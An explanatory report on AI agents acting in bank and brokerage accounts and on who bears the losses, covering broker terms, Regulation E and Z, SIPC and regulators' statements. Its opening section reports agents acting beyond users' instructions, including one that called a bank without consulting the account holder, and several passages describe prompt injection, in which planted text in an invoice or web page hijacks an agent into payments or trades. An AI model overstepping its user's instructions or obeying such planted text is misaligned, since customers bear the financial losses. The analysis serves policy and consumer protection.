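Claims that agents have overstepped at banks come from one report. *Scoop*, an October 22 Axios article (Mills, 2026), cites unnamed people who said that major American banks had detected outside agents in customer accounts. They said most of the agents had access because customers had shared their logins, but some had contacted call centers or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills described an agent that called a bank to complain without first consulting the account holder.

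The complaint by telephone is odd, but it is hard to interpret without the customer's instructions, which the banks may not have seen. If she had told her agent to get a $35 fee refunded, a call to the bank might be what she wanted, even if she expected an email. If she had asked only for a summary of her spending, the agent went well beyond the request. Mills reports that many banks generally cannot tell whether a user directed an agent's activity, which weakens their claim that some of the activity was independent.

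IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* notes that Reuters separately confirmed that the banks were blocking agents, but that only Axios reported agents exceeding their instructions. Mills herself said that the agents were not emptying accounts. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that most of the activity was customers letting agents act for them, perhaps in breach of the bank's terms but "in no way cyberattacks". He is probably right about most of the activity, judging by the published evidence. The unexplained cases matter more for security, but no bank has released details of any.

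### Why silence from brokers proves little

The Finder article reviewed the disclosures of five companies that offer trading agents, including Robinhood, Coinbase and Webull, and described no case of a customer losing money through an agent at any of them. The closest thing to a count of such incidents comes from Schwab, which blocks ten to twenty agents each week. National Law Review says these agents were trying to move clients' money. That is about 500 to 1,000 attempts a year, but Schwab has not said how many of those clients wanted the transfer.

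Losses could go unreported for several reasons. The products are new, and Robinhood's agent accounts hold little money on average, so many losses would be too small to lead to a lawsuit or news story. No rule appears to require brokers to publish their customers' losses through AI agents. A customer may also never learn that her agent was manipulated. If planted text leads it to buy a bad stock, she sees an ordinary trade that lost money. A hijacked agent may also still finish the task she gave it, as Jin and colleagues found on phones.

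Banks may not notice when an agent, rather than the customer, is using an account. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* quotes a man who built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that his own bank would distinguish their activity from his.

If only 1% of successful hijacks became public, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the first 300 had been reported (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If 10% became public, the chance would be about the same after 30 hijacks. The lack of reports is therefore decent evidence against thousands of hijacks, but weak evidence against dozens or even hundreds.

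### Attack compared with error

The known losses from cryptocurrency agents don't show that planted text costs users more than mistakes do. The three thefts add up to between $400,000 and $750,000, compared with about $250,000 on paper for Lobstar Wilde's mistake. But the attacker reportedly returned the money in the one clear hijack, AIXBT's loss came from a break-in, and nobody has established how the attacker reached Bankr's 14 wallets.

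In consumer products, reports of errors and unrequested actions are far more common than confirmed attacks. Part of this difference is probably real, because an agent can make a mistake on any task, while attackers have to get the agent to read their text. But a double booking shows up on the customer's card statement, while competent attackers try to avoid leaving such obvious evidence, so complaints will overstate the share of incidents caused by errors.

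Attackers also have a reason to prefer cryptocurrency for now, because the agents in these cases could send money to anyone and nobody could reverse the transfer. Robinhood's agents can't move money out of the account, so we can't infer much from these cases about how often its customers will lose money. The cases are still a reason to keep that restriction, which protects customers when an agent makes a mistake as well as when it is hijacked.

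### Records that would separate the causes

Existing incident registers each cover only part of the problem. SlowMist keeps a public list of more than 2,300 cryptocurrency hacks, with the amount lost and the method of attack for each. It is a useful model, but it excludes errors such as an agent giving away its own tokens by mistake. The AI Incident Database accepts errors, but its reports are voluntary, and the people who compile its entries seldom have access to the logs. Its entry on AIXBT therefore describes the prompts as "alleged" and the bot as a "purported" trading agent.

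A useful incident report would include what the user asked for, what the agent read, what it did, who approved it, and how much money the user lost after any refund. Investigators could then tell whether the cause was a planted instruction, a false fact, a misread balance or a stolen password. Companies would also have to publish how many tasks their agents carried out, because 20 wrong purchases in 1,000 tasks is a much higher error rate than 20 in 10 million.

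Even a complete set of complaints would miss the losses that customers never notice. A regulator could find some of them by randomly sampling agents' orders and asking customers whether they had wanted each one. Investigators would then examine the unwanted orders with the customers' permission. If most came from misread instructions or wrong figures, companies would gain more from confirming the task and checking amounts than from better filters against prompt injection. If a large share came from text written by outsiders, that would be a reason to restrict what agents may read before they trade.

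When the broker doesn't run the agent itself, the broker has the orders and the AI company has the conversation, so neither can usually establish alone why a trade was made. To match a trade to the request and the text that led to it, an investigator would need both companies to record the same reference number for each order.

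## Who bears the loss

In the United States, customers usually bear the loss from an agent's bad trade, even when investigators can establish why the agent made it. Brokers' terms make customers responsible for what their agents do, and investor insurance does not cover unwanted trades. A federal rule protects bank customers from unauthorized payments, but an exception may exclude payments made by an agent they gave access to their account.

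Who bears a loss affects how much companies spend on preventing it. Suppose a broker could prevent $3 million a year in unwanted trades by spending $1 million on better limits. If it had to repay customers, the limits would save it a net $2 million. If customers bore the losses, the broker would keep only the business it would otherwise have lost to complaints, and if that were worth $300,000, the limits would lose it $700,000. But full repayment would give customers little reason to read what they approve.

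### What the contracts say

A customer who opens an agent account at Robinhood authorizes outside agents to trade for her and assumes all risk for their orders. Robinhood says its support staff will help resolve disputes by reviewing what agents did, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*. But it also says it isn't responsible for losses from an agent's decisions, so a customer who proves that her agent ignored her instructions may still get nothing back.

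Robinhood chooses the models and builds the tools for its in-app agent, so it has more control over that agent's mistakes. The agreement for employees who tested it still placed responsibility for every trade on the user. It described the agent's output as coming from the outside model, not from Robinhood, and excluded liability for investment losses as far as the law allows. Testers also accepted responsibility for trading patterns that amounted to market manipulation, including unintentional ones. The public terms may be different.

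Public's *Agentic Brokerage Agreement* covers a more limited agent. The customer describes what she wants, the AI turns it into a set of recurring or conditional transactions, and she confirms them on a screen. Public then carries them out without alerting her first. She is responsible for checking the instructions before they start and for reviewing every completed transaction.

Under the agreement, Public also accepts no responsibility for the result of a trade based on incorrect outside data. It excludes all damages related to the customer's instructions or the AI's responses, which would cover most of an agent's mistakes. For other direct damages, it limits its liability to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months, so a customer who paid nothing could recover nothing. The customer also agrees to cover Public's losses and legal fees if her use of the service leads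 to a claim against the company.

The table also includes SoFi and Coinbase, based on the Finder review that Boston 25 News republished, and Google, based on its Gemini help page.

| Product | What the company says about responsibility |
|---|---|
| Robinhood, outside agents | The customer assumes all risk for the agent's orders |
| Public, Agents | The customer is solely responsible for her instructions and the resulting orders |
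| SoFi, Composer | The customer makes the final decision on every trade; departing from the strategy's logic is at her own risk |
| Coinbase for Agents | The customer takes full responsibility for her trading |
| Google, Gemini screen automation | The user is responsible for what Gemini does |

The companies have more reason to hold customers responsible when customers make more of the decisions. A SoFi customer approves a fixed strategy that she can first test on past prices. Under the *Cortex Agreement*, Robinhood's older assistant, Cortex, fills in an order but cannot submit it until the customer presses the final button. A customer whose agent trades overnight on news she has never seen has decided much less, yet she bears the same responsibility.

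### Why investor insurance does not pay

The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) protects customers when a brokerage firm fails and their assets are missing. It covers up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 in cash. It doesn't cover falls in an investment's value or losses from bad advice.

Suppose an agent spends $2,000 on a stock its owner never asked for, and the total value of the shares falls to $400. SIPC would not cover the loss, because the broker is still in business and the owner's account still holds every share the agent bought. If the broker later failed and could not find the shares, SIPC would return them at whatever they were then worth.

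### Regulation E and a hijacked payment

Bank customers have stronger protection under Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. A customer whose debit card is stolen can lose at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of finding out. She can lose up to $500 if she takes longer, and more if she doesn't report unauthorized transfers within 60 days after they appear on a statement.

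Under the regulation, a transfer is unauthorized if a person other than the consumer initiates it without "actual authority" and she receives no benefit from it. But if she gave that person her card, password or other means of access, his transfers count as authorized until she tells the bank that they no longer are. Under the official commentary, this is true even when he exceeds the authority she gave him. If she lends her brother her card to withdraw $50 and he takes $500, she bears the whole loss. Transfers by someone who got the card from her by fraud or robbery are still unauthorized.

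Suppose a customer gives an agent her bank login to pay her bills, and an instruction hidden in an invoice makes it send $2,000 to a stranger. She did not want the payment and gained nothing from it. How much she can recover from the bank depends on who initiated the payment. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, so the agent doesn't qualify.

| Who initiated the payment? | The argument | Who bears the loss, between her and the bank |
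|---|---|---|
| The customer | The agent is her tool, like a web browser | The customer |
| The AI company | Its service used the login she supplied | The customer, because she gave it access |
| The attacker | He caused the payment, and she never gave him access | The bank, apart from the $50 or more she may owe |

The third reading best fits the purpose of the rule, which is to protect people from thieves. But the bank can argue that the attacker never obtained the customer's login and only deceived a service that had it. That argument fits the wording of the exception quite well, so a customer who shared her password cannot count on a refund. No court or regulator appears to have decided the question. If the agent paid the wrong person by mistake, with no attacker involved, her claim against the bank would be even weaker.

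JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon seems to have had such cases in mind when he warned customers who give outside agents access to their accounts. "There's a liability transfer. They should understand the liability transfer," he said, as Pan reported. He may be right about shared passwords, but a bank can't make this transfer through its own terms, because the Act forbids agreements that waive a consumer's rights under it. Wells Fargo's policy that customers use agents at their own risk therefore can't take away any protection Regulation E gives them.

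An official connection could make it easier for a customer to recover a loss. If her bank lets the agent pay only her electricity company, but a fault in the bank's software allows a payment to a stranger, the bank's own records would show that she had not authorized that payment. She would have a much stronger claim than if she had given the agent a password with full access to her account.

### The same hijack in a brokerage account

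If the planted text instead makes an agent buy $2,000 of a nearly worthless stock, Regulation E does not help her, because it excludes transfers whose main purpose is to buy or sell a security through a regulated broker. The exclusion applies whether she, the AI company or the attacker initiated the order. Public's agents can also transfer money, and the regulation might cover a transfer unrelated to buying a security.

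She could still claim that the broker broke its contract, was negligent or failed to supervise trading properly. Her claim would be strongest if she had turned on approvals and the broker executed the order without one. It would be weak if an outside agent had placed an order within all her limits. The broker could invoke apparent authority, a legal principle that lets others rely on the authority someone appears to have given an agent. *Agentic AI* (2026), training material from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, explains that the principle can make a user liable even when an AI agent oversteps her instructions.

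Robinhood's employee agreement sends disputes to arbitration under the company's ordinary customer agreement. An arbitrator can order a refund, but the decision doesn't bind the next arbitrator, so the law could remain unsettled even if many customers won.

### Credit cards and mistaken purchases

A different federal rule, Regulation Z, generally limits a credit card holder's loss from unauthorized use to $50. Use is unauthorized only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. A customer who gives an agent her card to buy groceries will have trouble showing that the agent lacked authority when it buys the wrong ones. Kiplinger quotes Aaron Painter, the chief executive of the identity company Nametag, as saying that banks view such purchases as the customer's responsibility.

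Kiplinger names American Express as the only credit card provider that offers protection against incorrect purchases by AI agents. The value of this protection depends on which agents and mistakes it covers, but it shows that a company can choose to take on some of the risk. Doing so is easier for a card company than for a broker because a shop can often take back an unwanted purchase.

### What regulators have said

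FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, discussed agents in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), published in December 2025, before Robinhood opened its accounts to them. It warned that agents may act without human approval, exceed their authority, misuse sensitive data and make decisions that are hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider tracking agents' actions, restricting what they can do and deciding where a person should step in. The report added no new requirements, but FINRA's existing rules, including the one that requires a reasonably designed system of supervision, apply whatever technology a firm uses.

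FINRA executive Steve Randich repeated in October that firms' obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. The broker's duties are clear enough for an agent it runs, but less clear for one the customer brings. Robinhood says it doesn't supervise or audit customers' agents, but it receives and executes their orders. FINRA has not said whether supervising the orders is enough.

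In a June 23 letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), seven House Democrats asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces any of a broker's duties, and when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They also asked whether the SEC had required order limits or approvals, and whether it had assessed the danger of prompt injection and false information.

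The lawmakers asked the SEC to respond by July 31. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public reply by August 13, and the Finder review also identified none. The SEC may have replied privately, and it didn't have to reply at all because the letter was a request from members of the minority party.

According to elmerdata.ai, SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in May that regulated firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy. The blog points out that this principle is hard to apply to an outside agent. The broker provides the account, an AI company provides the model, and the customer connects them, so each can say that somebody else deployed the tool. Atkins may not be in a hurry to write a detailed rule. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, he warned that an SEC too inclined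 to treat new things as suspect can suffocate innovation.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) says regulated firms and their senior managers remain responsible for complying with the rules even when someone else supplies their AI, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. Firms should work out how to recognize a customer's agent and what the customer has allowed it to do. The FCA also asks them to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, and what liability they would take on by doing so. An AI company whose agent makes payments or gives financial advice may need authorization, even if the company calls itself a technology provider.

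This guidance tells British firms to consider liability but doesn't specify who must repay a customer after a hijack. Britain already has a rule for a similar problem. Since October 2024, banks have generally had to reimburse people up to £85,000 when criminals trick them into making bank transfers. The sending and receiving banks share the cost. The regulator wrote the rule for deceived people, and how it would apply to a deceived agent is uncertain. Singapore's authorities have so far concentrated on prevention by advising people to keep personal agents away from their bank accounts.

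### Whether choosing an agent means accepting its losses

The companies argue that the customer chose the agent, wrote its instructions and decided how much money to give it. A broker that cannot see her conversation with an outside agent may be unable to tell a foolish order from a hijacked one. If it had to refund every trade she said she hadn't wanted, she could keep the trades that made money and dispute the ones that lost money.

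Critics reply that her choice gave her very little control over the risk. She can keep the account small and leave approvals on, but she can't train the model or make the broker's servers reject suspicious orders. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident losses should generally fall on the party that can avoid them most cheaply. When an agent trades thousands of customers' accounts, that party will often be a company, because it can build one protection for all of them.

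Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a version of this argument to Congress in September. He opposed exempting AI developers from liability and said the best guarantee of safety was for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". Such liability would give developers a strong reason to prevent hijacks. It works less well for losses caused by a customer's own reckless strategy or by a broker's failure to enforce a limit.

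The critics have the better argument when a company controls the protection that failed. A broker that promises a $200 cap should bear the loss if it executes a $2,000 order. A customer who turns approvals off, sets no limits and asks for risky stocks has a much weaker claim if one of those stocks falls. The hardest case is a hijack that stays within every limit, such as a $200 purchase prompted by text in a web page. The AI company is probably best placed to prevent another hijack, but the customer would need the company's logs to prove what happened.

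*Agents at the Gate* (2026), a LexBlog article by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, predicts that developers, platforms and users will contest responsibility for years unless Congress provides a clearer framework. The lawyers compare the dispute to the unresolved litigation over whether developers of cryptocurrency software are responsible for what others do with it. They also note that fraud and market manipulation often require proof of intent or recklessness, which is hard to establish when software chose the orders.

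In October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, under which developers could be liable if they knew an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. The bill is narrow and would do little for a customer whose agent bought a bad stock through a connection she had approved.

### The rules that would settle it

For bank payments, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could largely settle who bears the loss by amending its commentary on Regulation E. It would have to say who initiates a payment when planted text hijacks an agent, and whether giving an agent access counts as giving a "person" access. It could treat a hijacked payment through an official connection as unauthorized, while leaving customers with more of the risk when they share a password. Banks would then have a reason to secure their connections, although some might offer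 none instead. A federal appeals court could also decide this, but its ruling would bind only the courts in its region.

For stock trades, the most useful step would be an SEC rule to settle the lawmakers' question about outside agents. The rule could require brokers to refund losses on orders that exceed a customer's limits or lack an approval she required. Brokers can check both in their own records, so customers would not be able to dispute trades just because they lost money. The SEC would have to decide separately whether an in-app agent that picks stocks is making recommendations. If it is, the broker would have to act in the customer's best interest when the agent picks stocks, whatever the broker's terms say about who made the decision.
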